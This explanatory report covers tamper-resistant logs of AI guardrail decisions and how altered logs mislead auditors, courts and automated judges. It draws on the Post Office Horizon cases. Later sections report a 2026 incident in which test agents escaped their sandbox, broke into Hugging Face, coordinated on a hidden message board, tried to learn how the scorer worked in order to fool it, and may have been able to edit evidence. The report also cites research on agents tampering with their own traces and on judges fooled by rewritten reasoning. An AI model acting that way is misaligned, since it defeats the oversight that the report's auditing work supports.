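# Tamper-resistant logs of AI guardrail decisions, and why evaluators depend on them

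## What is a guardrail decision log, and who relies on it?

A guardrail is a rule or classifier outside an AI system's main model that allows the model's inputs or outputs, blocks them, or escalates them to a person or a stricter check. Each time a guardrail makes a decision, the software around it can write a short entry recording what the guardrail checked, which version of the policy applied, what the decision was and when it was made. Each entry is a decision record, and the sequence of records is the decision log. The operator, the organisation that runs the AI system, usually keeps the log on machines it controls.

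Guardrail decisions leave little evidence outside the log. The user sees a refusal if the request is blocked, or an ordinary-looking reply if it is allowed. Someone who asks six months later whether the guardrail worked will depend on the log, and often has no other evidence. An evaluator is anyone in that position: an auditor, a regulator, an incident investigator, the operator's own safety team, or a program that grades the behaviour of AI systems.

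### Where a guardrail acts, and how a decision reaches the log

Operators usually place guardrails at three points. In *Guardrails and human review*, OpenAI's guide for developers who build agents with its software, input guardrails check a request before the main model runs, and output guardrails check the final answer before it leaves the system. Tool guardrails check the arguments or results of a tool call, where the model uses other software to do something such as cancel an order. Microsoft offers four points in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, because it treats a tool's response separately. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI agent security, instead counts checks on tool calls as output guardrails.

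In OpenAI's software, an input guardrail runs only for the first agent in a chain, and an output guardrail runs only for the agent that produces the final answer. Neither one checks a tool call made by an agent in the middle. Unless the developer attaches a check to that tool, the log will contain no guardrail decision about the call.

Suppose a user asks a customer-support assistant for an email that impersonates a bank's fraud department and requests passwords. The application passes the text to an input guardrail before the main model receives it. The guardrail, a classifier, scores the text 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means almost certain fraud. The policy in force sets the threshold at 0.80, so the verdict is "block". The application returns a standard refusal and never calls the main model. The guardrail software then appends a decision record to the log.

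If the score had been 0.40, the model would have drafted an answer, and an output guardrail would have checked the draft and left a second record. If the model had then tried to send the email through a tool, a tool guardrail could have checked the recipient and the text, and the application could have paused for human approval. During such a pause, OpenAI's software records an "approval interruption" in place of the tool call. The run resumes from its saved state once the application has approved or rejected the call.

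### One decision record, field by field

The record of the blocked fraud request might look like this. The values are invented.

| Field | Sample value | What a later reader needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 March 2026, 09:26:53.412 UTC | Placing the decision in a timeline, and finding the policy current at that moment |
| Sequence number | 48,213 | Ordering decisions when clocks disagree; noticing a gap |
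| Hash of the input | 9c41…07e7 (shortened) | Matching the record to a copy of the request kept elsewhere |
| Guardrail version | fraud classifier 4.2 | Knowing which program produced the score |
| Policy version | fraud policy 17 | Knowing which rule the verdict had to follow |
| Score and threshold | 0.91 against 0.80 | Recomputing the verdict; seeing how close the case was |
| Verdict | block | Counting what the guardrail decided |
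| Human override | none | Telling a person's decision from a malfunction |
| Action taken | refusal returned, main model not called | Knowing what happened to the request |

The list combines fields from more than one source. Most of them appear in *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed logging format submitted as an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises internet protocols. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a prototype whose records contain much of the same information and also distinguish between the action the model proposed, the command that ran, and the command's effects.

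The policy version is the easiest field to leave out and probably the worst one to lose. General rules for audit records do not specifically require it. One widely used security control, as published in Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, requires the type of event, its time, place, source and outcome, and the identities involved. A guardrail record could include all of these and still give a reader no way to check the verdict. If the record names policy 17, the reader can look up that policy's threshold of 0.80, compare it with the score of 0.91, and agree that the guardrail should have blocked. If policy 16 had been in force with a threshold of 0.95, the correct verdict for the same score would have been "allow", and the recorded block would be evidence of a fault. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls an assessment with a missing required field undecidable,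 meaning that the evidence does not settle it either way.

Log formats differ in whether they record the policy version. Open Policy Agent is a general-purpose engine for policy rules, and its *Decision Logs* documentation lists a field for the policy revision at the time of evaluation. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailDetails* defines fifteen fields for a guardrail evaluation, including an optional one for the policy version. Only the decision type and target type are required. Sharif's draft has an optional field for the policy or rule behind a decision, but no separate field for its version. NVIDIA's *Span Reference* lists no policy-version field for its guardrail software.

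The guardrail needs its own version because a retrained classifier can score the same text differently even when the policy has not changed. When there are several guardrails, a reader must also know which one applied. In Foundry, a guardrail assigned to an agent fully replaces the guardrail of the underlying model. Microsoft gives the example of a model whose violence filter flags only the most severe content and an agent, built on that model, whose filter flags low severity and above. The agent's filter would flag a mildly violent message that the model's filter would allow.

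A guardrail's verdict can differ from the action that follows. Foundry allows a control on a model to "annotate" risky content without blocking it, so the log can show a detection next to a reply that was still delivered. OpenAI's software can run an input guardrail in parallel with the main model to save time, so a "block" verdict does not establish that the model never started work. The override field shows when a person caused the difference. Without it, a score of 0.91 followed by a delivered reply would look like a malfunction, even if a supervisor had released the message. Sharif's version of the field holds an identifier for the person, a reason, and the action that would have followed without the intervention. Bindschaedler and colleagues want an approval to carry a cryptographic signature or token that ties the approver to the specific action, since software can write any name into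 a text field.

The log stores a hash of the input instead of the customer's words. If the user later produces the original message, a reader can hash it and see whether it matches. But nobody can tell from the hash alone whether the request was harmful, so the operator has to keep the text somewhere else if anyone is to check the guardrail's decision.

A useful test for any field is to remove it and ask what a reader can no longer do. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) applies this test to four uses of a record: explaining a decision, setting limits on what others may rely on it for, deriving it again, and challenging it. The paper concerns decisions that call for judgement, such as releasing an image for a campaign. Many guardrail verdicts are more mechanical, but the test carries over well enough. What people put in the fields also matters. Brandes examined 25 of the statements of reasons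 that online platforms file under the EU's Digital Services Act when they restrict content. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule cited. The sample is small, and a language model did the coding with the author checking it, but the result suggests that a record can follow its format and still be of little use to anyone.

### What each evaluator takes from the log

The rest of this report uses one example. A guardrail screens 100,000 requests at the input point and writes one record for each. It correctly blocks 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests and mistakenly blocks 990 of the 99,000 harmless ones.

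| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |
| All requests | 1,890 | 98,110 | 100,000 |

An auditor wants to know how often the guardrail blocks harmful and harmless requests. It blocks 900 of 1,000 harmful requests, so its block rate is 90% and its miss rate is 10%. It also wrongly blocks 990 of 99,000 harmless requests, or 1%. Because harmless requests are so much more common, these wrongful blocks make up more than half of all blocks.

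The log by itself provides only the bottom row of the table. To fill in the other two rows, someone has to go back to the requests and label them as harmful or harmless. The misses are hard to find because they make up only 100 of the 98,110 allowed records. An auditor who draws 1,000 allowed records at random should expect to find about one. An auditor can't calculate the miss rate from a log that keeps only the blocks, and because the rate depends on so few records, altering a handful of them can distort it badly.

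A regulator may care less about rates than about whether a rule was in force. The claim "Fraud policy 17 applied to every request in March" can be checked against the records if each one holds a time and a policy version. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, lists what such a claim must specify before anyone reads the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds. Zhao also separates a configuration, which shows what a system could do, from the record of a run, which shows what it did. The settings file for policy 17 is evidence that someone intended to apply it, while the March records are evidence that the guardrail applied it.

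An incident investigator first needs to know the order of events. Bindschaedler and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that deletes a production database. The investigator has to establish which tool call ran, which guardrail evaluated it and whether a human approved it. Structured fields make this much easier. In their tests on simulated incidents, every record that a structured query for guardrail decisions returned was relevant, compared with 1.3% of those from an unstructured text search.

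The operator's safety team reads the same records to tune the system. With scores in the log, the team can work out how many requests a threshold of 0.70 would have blocked and see whether scores drift after an update.

An automated judge is a program, often itself a language model, that reads a transcript of what an AI system did and grades it. The guardrail's decisions appear as lines in that transcript. If the line showing that a guardrail stopped a dangerous tool call is missing, the judge may grade the system as though the call had gone through. A human investigator might ask the operator about an odd gap, but a judge that receives only the transcript has no other record to check it against.

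### Four properties that people confuse

An operator that calls its logs trustworthy may mean that they have any of four properties, and a log can have some of these without the others.

A record is unaltered if its contents are the same as when the software wrote it. If an employee changes record 48,213 from "block" to "allow" a week later, the record has been altered.

A record is authentic if the source named in it wrote it. A record that an intruder adds under the guardrail's name is inauthentic, even if nobody changes it afterwards.

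A log is complete if every decision that should have a record has one. Zhao describes a hypothetical case in which an agent's log passes its cryptographic checks and shows three external emails with attachments, while the mail gateway, a separate system, shows four from the same account. Someone may have deleted an entry, the agent may have sent the fourth email outside its logged path, or a person may have used the account. Checking the three recorded entries more closely will not show which of these happened. Gaps can also occur without an attacker. Open Policy Agent lets operators write rules that drop whole classes of decisions from the log, and it discards events that exceed a rate limit set by the operator.

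A record can be authentic and unaltered but still false, meaning that it never matched what happened. For example, software can write "blocked, refusal returned" and then deliver the answer because of a bug. Brandes built a set of mechanical checks for decision records and reports that a false record passes all of them. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept a similar limit, as their recorder cannot guarantee that new entries are true once an attacker controls the machine. They also don't aim for completeness, because the recorder protects only the events that reach it.

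Financial auditors have long drawn part of this distinction. Zhao cites an international auditing standard that separates occurrence (the recorded events took place) from completeness (every event was recorded).

Whether the guardrail decided well is a further question. All 990 mistaken blocks in the running example could have records with all four properties.

### Tamper-evident, tamper-proof, and the basic tools

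A log is tamper-evident if someone who checks it can detect an alteration, so it offers no protection unless someone does check. A log is tamper-proof if its construction prevents alteration, which in practice always means alteration by some stated attacker. For example, storage that an ordinary administrator cannot overwrite may offer no protection against whoever owns the storage account. "Tamper-resistant" covers logs that rely on detection, prevention or both. Writers on the subject often ask for more than resistance. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, an article for heads of corporate security, calls for "immutable" logs. Zhao, by contrast, lists "tamper-proof" among the things that no record can establish, and advises buyers who hear the phrase to ask which record the agent does not write.

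Tamper-resistant logs rely mainly on three cryptographic tools. The first is a hash, a short fixed-length fingerprint of data. SHA-256, the function in Sharif's draft, turns a record of any size into 64 characters, and changing one letter of the record gives a different result. Matching hashes show that two pieces of data are the same, but not who wrote them, because anyone can compute a hash.

A message authentication code is a short tag that a program computes from data and a secret key. Anyone who holds the key can recompute the tag and, if it matches, conclude that a key holder made it and that the data has not changed since. Because the writer and the checker share the key, the checker could also have made the tag, so it is weak evidence in a dispute between them.

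A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The writer signs with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key, which cannot be used to sign. Outside evaluators can therefore check a record without holding any of the operator's secrets. In Sharif's draft, the signing key belongs to the agent, so anyone who gains control of that key can sign a false record or rewrite an old one and sign it again.

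## Why does an altered log make a judgement unreliable?

If someone rewrites one record in a log, an evaluator who reads the log will be wrong about that request. Whether the evaluator also misjudges the guardrail depends on how they reach their verdict and which record changed.

### From the events to the verdict

Very few evaluators watch a guardrail as it runs. An evaluator wants the verdict V to depend on the events E but can compute it only from the log L, so V = f(L) for some rule f. V therefore reflects E only as far as L does. One such rule is to pass the system if the guardrail blocked at least 95% of the harmful requests in the log.

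Now suppose that someone who wants the system to pass can change the log without leaving a trace. This could be an employee, an intruder or, in some settings, the AI system under evaluation. They could then edit a bad system's failing log until it matches the passing log of a good system. Because f returns the same answer for both, the verdict no longer separates good systems from bad ones. A more sophisticated f does not help much, because someone who can write any log can write the one a good system would have produced, and any function of the log alone gives the same answer for identical logs.

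Real editors have limited power to change a log, and not every operator with a bad result will cheat, so tampering usually makes logs less informative rather than useless. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all systems are good, and that with honest logs, good systems pass 95% of the time and bad ones 5%. A system with a passing log is then 95% likely to be good. If half of the operators with failing logs secretly rewrite them to pass, good systems pass 97.5% of the time and bad ones 52.5%, so a system with a passing log is only 65% likely to be good. If all of them rewrite their logs, every system passes and the probability stays at 50%, the auditor's estimate before reading the log.

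The 65% applies to every passing log, including unaltered ones, because the auditor cannot tell which logs were altered. The possibility of secret editing therefore harms honest operators too, so an operator with a good guardrail has a selfish reason to want a log that it can't change without being detected.

If a log may have been altered, it is easier to believe when it shows 100 missed requests than when it shows 20, because operators rarely forge evidence against themselves. But this holds only when the party being judged keeps the log. A party that uses its log against somebody else has an incentive to exaggerate the failures.

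The argument fails if the evaluator has independent evidence, such as Zhao's mail gateway, which showed four emails where the agent's log showed three. An auditor can also create such evidence by sending the guardrail 200 harmful requests and counting the refusals. A guardrail that blocks 90% of harmful requests will refuse about 180 of them, give or take about four. If the operator's log implies a rate of 97.8%, the auditor should have seen about 196 refusals, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap. However, this test only measures the guardrail as it is today, on requests the auditor thought of, and can't show whether the guardrail was running in March. Independence also depends on who controls the evidence, so a second copy of the log adds very little if it is on a server with the same administrator.

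It also fails, or nearly so, if the changes to the log are random and few.

### Eighty records out of 100,000

In the running example, the guardrail misses 100 of the 1,000 harmful requests, so its catch rate, the share of harmful requests it blocks, is 90%.

Someone deletes the records of 80 of the 100 misses, which removes 0.08% of the log and leaves 99,920 records. The auditor labels the remaining requests, finds that the guardrail blocked 900 of the 920 harmful ones, and reports a catch rate of 97.8%. The measured miss rate has fallen from 10% to 2.2%. The rate of wrongful blocks is still exactly 1%, since nobody touched the records used to calculate it, so the auditor sees no suspicious improvement there. The surviving records are all authentic and unaltered, but the log is no longer complete.

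The editor has to know which allowed requests were harmful, which the log does not record. Some of these misses can be found through user complaints, and more can be found by running a newer classifier over the old traffic. A safety team that looks for misses to fix them will therefore produce a list that a dishonest colleague could use to alter the log.

By contrast, if a disk fault destroyed 80 records at random, nearly all of them would be records of harmless requests. On average, the lost records would include 0.08 missed harmful requests and 0.72 correctly blocked ones. There is a 92% chance that none of the 100 misses would be lost. If the fault destroyed one miss and no correct blocks, the catch rate would become 900/999, or 90.1%. The chance of randomly losing 80 misses and nothing else is below 1 in 10^260.

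Even if the fault destroyed a random half of the log, 50,000 records, the measured catch rate would typically move by only about one percentage point. The 80 chosen deletions moved it by nearly eight. The number of missing records is therefore a poor indicator of the damage, which depends on whether the loss is related to the quantity the evaluator is measuring.

Accidental losses are not always random in this sense. Open Policy Agent discards events above a rate limit. If an attacker floods the system with harmful requests, the discarded records will come from the minutes when the guardrail was busiest and may have performed worst. The measured catch rate may then be too high, even though nobody tampered with the log.

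### Would someone notice?

A spot check may miss all 80 deletions. Suppose a separate system, such as the network gateway in front of the application, keeps its own copy of all 100,000 requests. The auditor draws 1,000 of them at random and looks for each one in the guardrail's log. Each deleted request has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all 80 are left out is 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one deletion, the auditor needs a sample of about 3,700.

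All of this assumes that the auditor samples from the gateway's copy. If the auditor samples from the guardrail's log instead, the sample can't include deleted requests, so checking it against the gateway won't reveal the deletions, however large the sample is. I suspect this mistake is easy to make, because the log is the file the auditor has at hand.

A sample of 3,700 records will turn up about three missing ones on average, which an operator can plausibly call a glitch. The auditor should then read those three requests in the gateway's copy. If all three are harmful requests that the guardrail let through, a glitch becomes very hard to believe, because a record lost at random has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being such a miss. If the outside copy contains the decisions as well as the requests, a program can compare all 100,000 records without sampling, and the auditor then only needs to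 establish who controls the copy.

Another reply is that small edits do not matter. For some measurements this is right. If someone deletes 80 of the 990 wrongful blocks, the rate of wrongful blocks falls from 1.00% to 0.92%, and few decisions would turn on that. The catch rate is more fragile because it rests on only 100 misses:

| Misses deleted | Share of the log | Measured catch rate | Chance that a 1,000-request spot check finds nothing |
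|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90.0% | no deletions to find |
| 20 | 0.02% | 91.8% | 82% |
| 53 | 0.053% | 95.0% | 59% |
| 80 | 0.08% | 97.8% | 45% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 100% | 37% |

If a contract requires a catch rate of 95%, 53 deletions turn a clear failure into a pass. The problem is worse when harmful requests are rarer. With 100 harmful requests among the 100,000 and 10 misses, an editor needs to delete only eight records to reach the same 97.8%, and the spot check will fail to detect the deletions 92% of the time. An incident investigation can depend on a single record. If investigators need to know whether a human approved the command that deleted the production database, and that record has been altered or deleted, the rest of the log may not help them even if it is accurate.

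If the 80 missed requests survive somewhere, the auditor can do without the log by running the guardrail again on the stored requests. Running all 100,000 through the same version of the classifier under the same policy gives the 90% figure again, but the auditor is then relying on the stored requests as independent evidence. If the editor deleted the requests along with their records, the re-run covers only 99,920 requests and returns 97.8% again, which seems to confirm the altered log.

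Re-running the guardrail on the stored requests shows what it would have decided, which can differ from what it did. Suppose the guardrail was offline for two hours in March and the application let everything through. For those two hours, the re-run will show blocks that never happened. The auditor also needs some assurance that the stored requests are the original ones, for instance because the operator committed to them at the time.

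### Judges that read transcripts

Automated judges are less able than human auditors to check a log, because most cannot request the gateway's copy or phone the operator. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), researchers rewrote the agents' reasoning in 800 web-agent trajectories but left the actions and observations unchanged. This raised the rate at which automated judges passed failed runs by up to 90%. Warning the judges not to trust the reasoning reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

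A trajectory here is the step-by-step record of what an agent observed, thought and did. Those judges could still have checked the reasoning against the true actions. But deleting a guardrail's "block" from a transcript removes the evidence that would have contradicted the false account.

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) describes a way to test, without human labels, whether judges notice that a trajectory has been damaged. The tester takes a correct trajectory, damages a copy in one known way, and asks the judge which of the two is better, so the right answer is known in advance. The judge sees each pair in both orders, which exposes any habit of preferring whichever comes first. Three of the paper's nine kinds of damage closely resemble tampering with a log: removing an intermediate step, changing the result a tool returned, and cutting the trajectory off at its midpoint.

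However, KC publishes no results for these nine. Its measurements cover ordinary text answers, damaged by methods such as dropping the last sentences or changing numbers. KC tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with 200 calls in each of four languages. The model chose the intact answer 81.5% of the time in English and 66% in Swahili, where guessing would give 50%. When KC swapped the order of the two answers, the model chose the same answer again for 63% of the English pairs and 48% of the Swahili ones. Each language had only ten reference answers, which KC acknowledges is too few for stable estimates. Larger models may well do better.

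A judge that failed KC's test would be a bad choice for reading unprotected logs, but even one that passed it on trajectories might still miss a deletion. KC's judge has the intact version beside the damaged one, whereas a judge in normal use gets a single transcript and has to notice that a line is missing, which is probably harder.

### The Post Office prosecutions

Courts are evaluators too, and in the British Post Office cases they relied for years on computer records that one side controlled. The records came from Horizon, an accounting system built and run by a company that is now part of Fujitsu. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a statutory public inquiry, dates the start of Horizon's roll-out to about September 1999.

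Subpostmasters, who ran local branches under contract, entered their transactions into Horizon, which calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold. If a branch held less, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible for the difference. Lloyd reports in *Post Office scandal* that around 1,000 people faced wrongful prosecution after Horizon made it appear that money was missing, and some went to prison.

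The UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes a common-law presumption in the criminal courts of England and Wales that the computer producing a record was working properly, unless someone produces evidence that it was not. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required the prosecution to show that the computer was reliable, but Parliament repealed it in 1999.

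A defendant needs evidence to rebut a presumption, and subpostmasters could get very little. Mr Justice Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, found that they could see their transaction logs for only 42 days, later extended to 60. The only record of which keys someone had pressed in the branch was in audit data that Fujitsu held. The Post Office could request that data, and Fujitsu had a scale of charges for supplying it. Horizon had no way for a subpostmaster to record that a figure was in dispute.

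Fraser was deciding a High Court civil claim by subpostmasters against the Post Office. One of the agreed questions was whether Fujitsu could insert, edit or delete transaction data in branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent, and he found that it could do all three. Before the trial, the two sides had disputed whether a subpostmaster could recognise an inserted transaction. When Fujitsu's witnesses gave evidence, they accepted that an insertion could look as though the subpostmaster had made it.

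The most powerful form of access was a database role called APPSUP. According to the experts on both sides, anyone who held it could do more or less whatever they wanted. Under Fujitsu's design, support staff were supposed to have the role only temporarily, for emergencies, but the whole support unit had it for years. In September 2011 an entry in Fujitsu's fault records described unaudited write access to the branch database as a security breach.

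The log that might have shown what these people did was almost useless. Fujitsu kept no logs of its privileged users before 2009. From then until July 2015, the logs recorded when a user logged on and off, but not what they did in between. The claimants' expert established that Fujitsu staff used APPSUP 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, or about once each working day according to the Post Office's expert. Neither expert could say with confidence how often anyone had altered branch data over the life of the system, and Fraser attributed this to Fujitsu's "plainly inadequate records".

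A record can be wrong without anyone having forged it on purpose. Fraser accepted evidence that 22 bugs had caused lasting errors in branch accounts, and a bug can produce a false shortfall. He also found that remote access had affected the reliability of some accounts. A court that saw only the resulting figure could not tell whether a shortfall came from theft, a software fault or a remote change.

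A fault from June 2017 shows how useful a detailed log can be when someone reads it. A customer paid £100 to top up an account. The counter log shows that the first attempt timed out and failed and the second succeeded, but Horizon charged the branch £200 for two top-ups. Fujitsu's note listed user error as a possible cause. Fraser read the log line by line and concluded that this suggestion had no foundation.

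In April 2021 the Court of Appeal ruled that Post Office prosecutions had been an abuse. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, wrote in his report's *Introduction* that some Fujitsu and Post Office employees knew that the later version of Horizon sometimes showed illusory gains and losses. Lloyd reports that compensation had passed £1.7 billion, for about 14,000 people, by 30 September 2026.

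In March 2026 the House of Lords debated an amendment to remove the presumption. Speakers in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) described it as still in force, with a narrower change to the rules of court in prospect. Ministers from successive governments had resisted going further, arguing that almost all criminal cases now involve computer evidence and that a new burden of proof could slow prosecutions generally. Baroness Kidron asked the minister how a person harmed by a computer error was supposed to argue their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

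## Who can alter a log, and what did the 2026 investigations rely on?

In the Horizon cases, the people who could secretly change a branch's accounts worked for the company that ran the system. An AI guardrail's log has more potential editors, possibly including the AI system whose behaviour it records.

### Eight ways to alter a log

Someone who can write to the log file can edit or delete any record in it, such as record 48,213, the blocked fraud request. They can cut the log off after record 48,212, as though nothing happened afterwards. They can reorder records so that a human approval that came after a tool call appears to come before it. They can also insert a record of a check that never took place, or backdate a record so that a policy adopted in April seems to have applied in March.

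These six powers all apply to a log that already exists. Preventing a record from being written requires earlier access, to switch off the logging, send the request around the guardrail, or set a rule that drops certain records. Someone who gains access a day later would have to delete the record instead.

Suppression is also less precise than deletion. In the running example, the editor deleted 80 records after learning that those requests were harmful. Someone who suppresses records in advance doesn't know which requests the guardrail will miss, so they need a rule, such as not logging any allowed request that scores above 0.60. That rule would also leave out some harmless requests. But a check for later changes wouldn't detect the missing records, because the log never contained them.

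The last power is to keep two versions of the log and show them to different people. For instance, an operator could show the safety team a version with 100 missed requests and the auditor a version with 20. The operator needs control over which copy each reader receives, but not early access, since they could make the second version the night before an audit.

No single defence covers all eight. Hash chains help detect changes to existing records, outside witnesses help detect conflicting versions of the same log, and independent counts help detect events that nobody recorded.

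### Who has these powers

The table below assumes an ordinary log with no special protection.

| Actor | Reason to alter the log | Edit, delete, cut off the end, reorder | Insert, backdate | Never write | Keep two versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside intruder | Hide a break-in or its extent | Yes, after taking over the log's server | Yes, after taking over the server | Only from the break-in onwards | Rarely, because readers get the log from someone else |
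| Employee | Hide a mistake or a fraud | Yes, with administrator rights | Yes, with administrator rights | Yes, if they control the guardrail's settings | Only if they also supply the log to readers |
| Operator | Pass an audit, avoid liability, win a customer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI agent | Get a better score or finish a blocked task | Yes, if it can write to the log | Yes, if it can write to the log | Yes, if it can stop the recorder or act outside the logged path | Unlikely, for the same reason as the intruder |
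| Storage company | Hide a loss of data, or oblige the operator, its customer | Yes | Yes | Only by discarding records as they arrive | Yes, if readers fetch the log from it |

These actors can overlap. An intruder with an administrator's password has the administrator's powers, and an employee may alter a log on the operator's orders or against its interests. Actual access matters more than intended access, as Fujitsu's emergency database role showed.

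The operator is the hardest actor to defend against because it can instruct the employees, choose the storage company, hold the signing keys and answer the auditor's questions. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article about an open-source logging tool for AI agents, describes an operator that deletes an embarrassing day from its own hash-chained log and recomputes the hashes so that the shortened log still passes its own check. This weakness is real, though Brian Kuan, who wrote the tool, has a commercial reason to stress it because he hopes to fund the tool by running a witness service.

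A storage company fully controls the files but usually has the least interest in their contents. If the operator encrypts each record before uploading it, the company can still lose, withhold or reorder records, but it can't pick out the damaging ones by reading them.

AI agents are the newest actors in the table. *LLM Agents Can Easily Tamper With Their Own Traces* (Qin, Schmotz and colleagues, September 2026) reports tests in which agents with write access to their own traces altered them. The program that records an agent's actions must therefore run where the agent cannot tamper with it.

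### What Hugging Face could see

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must find and exploit weaknesses in software.

OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, so there was no log of those safeguards' decisions. Investigators had to reconstruct events from other records. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI argues that its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. This is a claim about what would have happened, as is the result of re-running a guardrail on stored requests.

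Hugging Face, the victim, published first. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, the company says it ran AI analysis over "the full attacker action log", which had more than 17,000 events. It did not yet know which model was behind the attack. The company also mentions "tens of thousands of automated actions" in the disclosure, so even by its own account, the log may have been incomplete.

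Hugging Face published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), eleven days later. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its summary, which confirms that the company retrieved only "some of the agent logs", from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. Hugging Face matched these with logs from its own platform and recovered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. It could decode only most of the agents' encrypted material. "Full" in the first disclosure can therefore only mean the whole log that the company had. The count of 17,600 covers only what survived, and nobody outside OpenAI could say how much was missing.

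The gap matters most for the question of motive, because a log of actions shows which files an agent opened, but several motives could explain the same action. Hugging Face wrote that, as far as it could infer, "the agent" was trying to steal the benchmark's solutions. Outside investigators who later read the agents' reasoning found that about 700 agents had taken part. The investigators thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, and cared less about the answer keys.

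Hugging Face's published account seems to have changed as well. In skybrian's copy, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the customer content the agents accessed "was the set of ExploitGym/CyberGym challenge solutions". In Schneier's copy, it was five datasets whose names and files "suggest a connection" to such challenges. The second is a weaker claim, and readers can notice the difference because two outsiders kept copies.

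More evidence came from a threat-intelligence team that neither company controlled. The team, writing in SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, had automatically catalogued two public repositories where agents stored working files, listing 544 objects and retrieving 510 of them. The uploads span 8 hours and 36 minutes of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours. Investigators can compare them with the companies' reconstructions of that period, but the uploads can't establish what happened in the rest of the campaign.

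### What OpenAI gave the outside investigators

OpenAI held the fullest records of the agents' behaviour, but did not connect that behaviour to the attack until a week after the attack ended. Its technical report says that the company detected suspicious activity on 19 July and made the connection on 20 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports, based on OpenAI's conference talk, that the company found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

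OpenAI investigated its own incident and hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was also working with METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI systems. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

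The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This set probably overrepresented agents that joined the attack, so it is a poor basis for estimating how many did not. After the investigators pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI gave them an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, selected by searching for agents that used an unsanctioned message board. Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another had been communicating through this board. Together, the two sets contained about 1,300 distinct transcripts, all with the agents' raw reasoning.

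The investigators also received a copy of the message board, whose 1.2 million entries made up over 70,000 messages and files. They concluded from these records that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board. The later visits led them to revise their report substantially. They did not learn until the third visit that a term they had read as a phase of a project was an agent's name.

OpenAI set the period the investigation covered, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives as 7 to 13 July. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they saw dated from 7 July or later. They had not seen OpenAI's report before it was published, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

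OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators state that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They also say they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this worry influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions.

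A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* calls the investigation's terms "extremely restrictive" and wants access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The investigators praise OpenAI for answering questions and providing more data when asked. Both reactions seem fair. OpenAI shared far more than the defendants in the Horizon cases got, but it had to agree to each extension of access. The investigators' evidence that nobody had redacted the transcripts was OpenAI's word and the fact that they hadn't noticed anything missing.

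### Gaps in OpenAI's records

The agents had used an earlier message board before the attack. OpenAI moved to a fresh installation of the board's software on 6 July, and told the investigators that this had erased all the messages. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) also reports that OpenAI had cleared the board by that date. But OpenAI's technical report says that on 5 July it took the old installation offline and "preserved its storage". These accounts are compatible, because the messages could have disappeared from the running system but survived in the preserved copy.

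Wijk and colleagues saw one transcript from before the wipe and no board activity from 26 June to 6 July. OpenAI assured them that they were missing no critical steps from that period, but OpenAI's own report describes agents with administrator access sharing credentials over the board during those days. Judging whether any of that was critical would have required messages that the outside investigators did not have.

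A second gap is at the other end of the period. Agents kept compromising parts of OpenAI's infrastructure between 13 and 19 July. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the later board, they had administrator rights over the system that held it. So the agents under investigation may for a time have been able to alter a main source of evidence against them. Wijk and colleagues think a material change is unlikely, since the agents they saw trying to edit or delete messages failed and generally had little reason to try. But they "cannot rule it out", and they had no transcripts from those six days.

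Even within the agreed period, most transcripts lacked some activity. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. This checked the transcripts against a separate record, as an auditor does when sampling from the gateway's copy. They concluded that agents in their dataset had written well over 95% of the messages, and that the dataset contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. But both records came from OpenAI, so the comparison could not have revealed anything missing from both.

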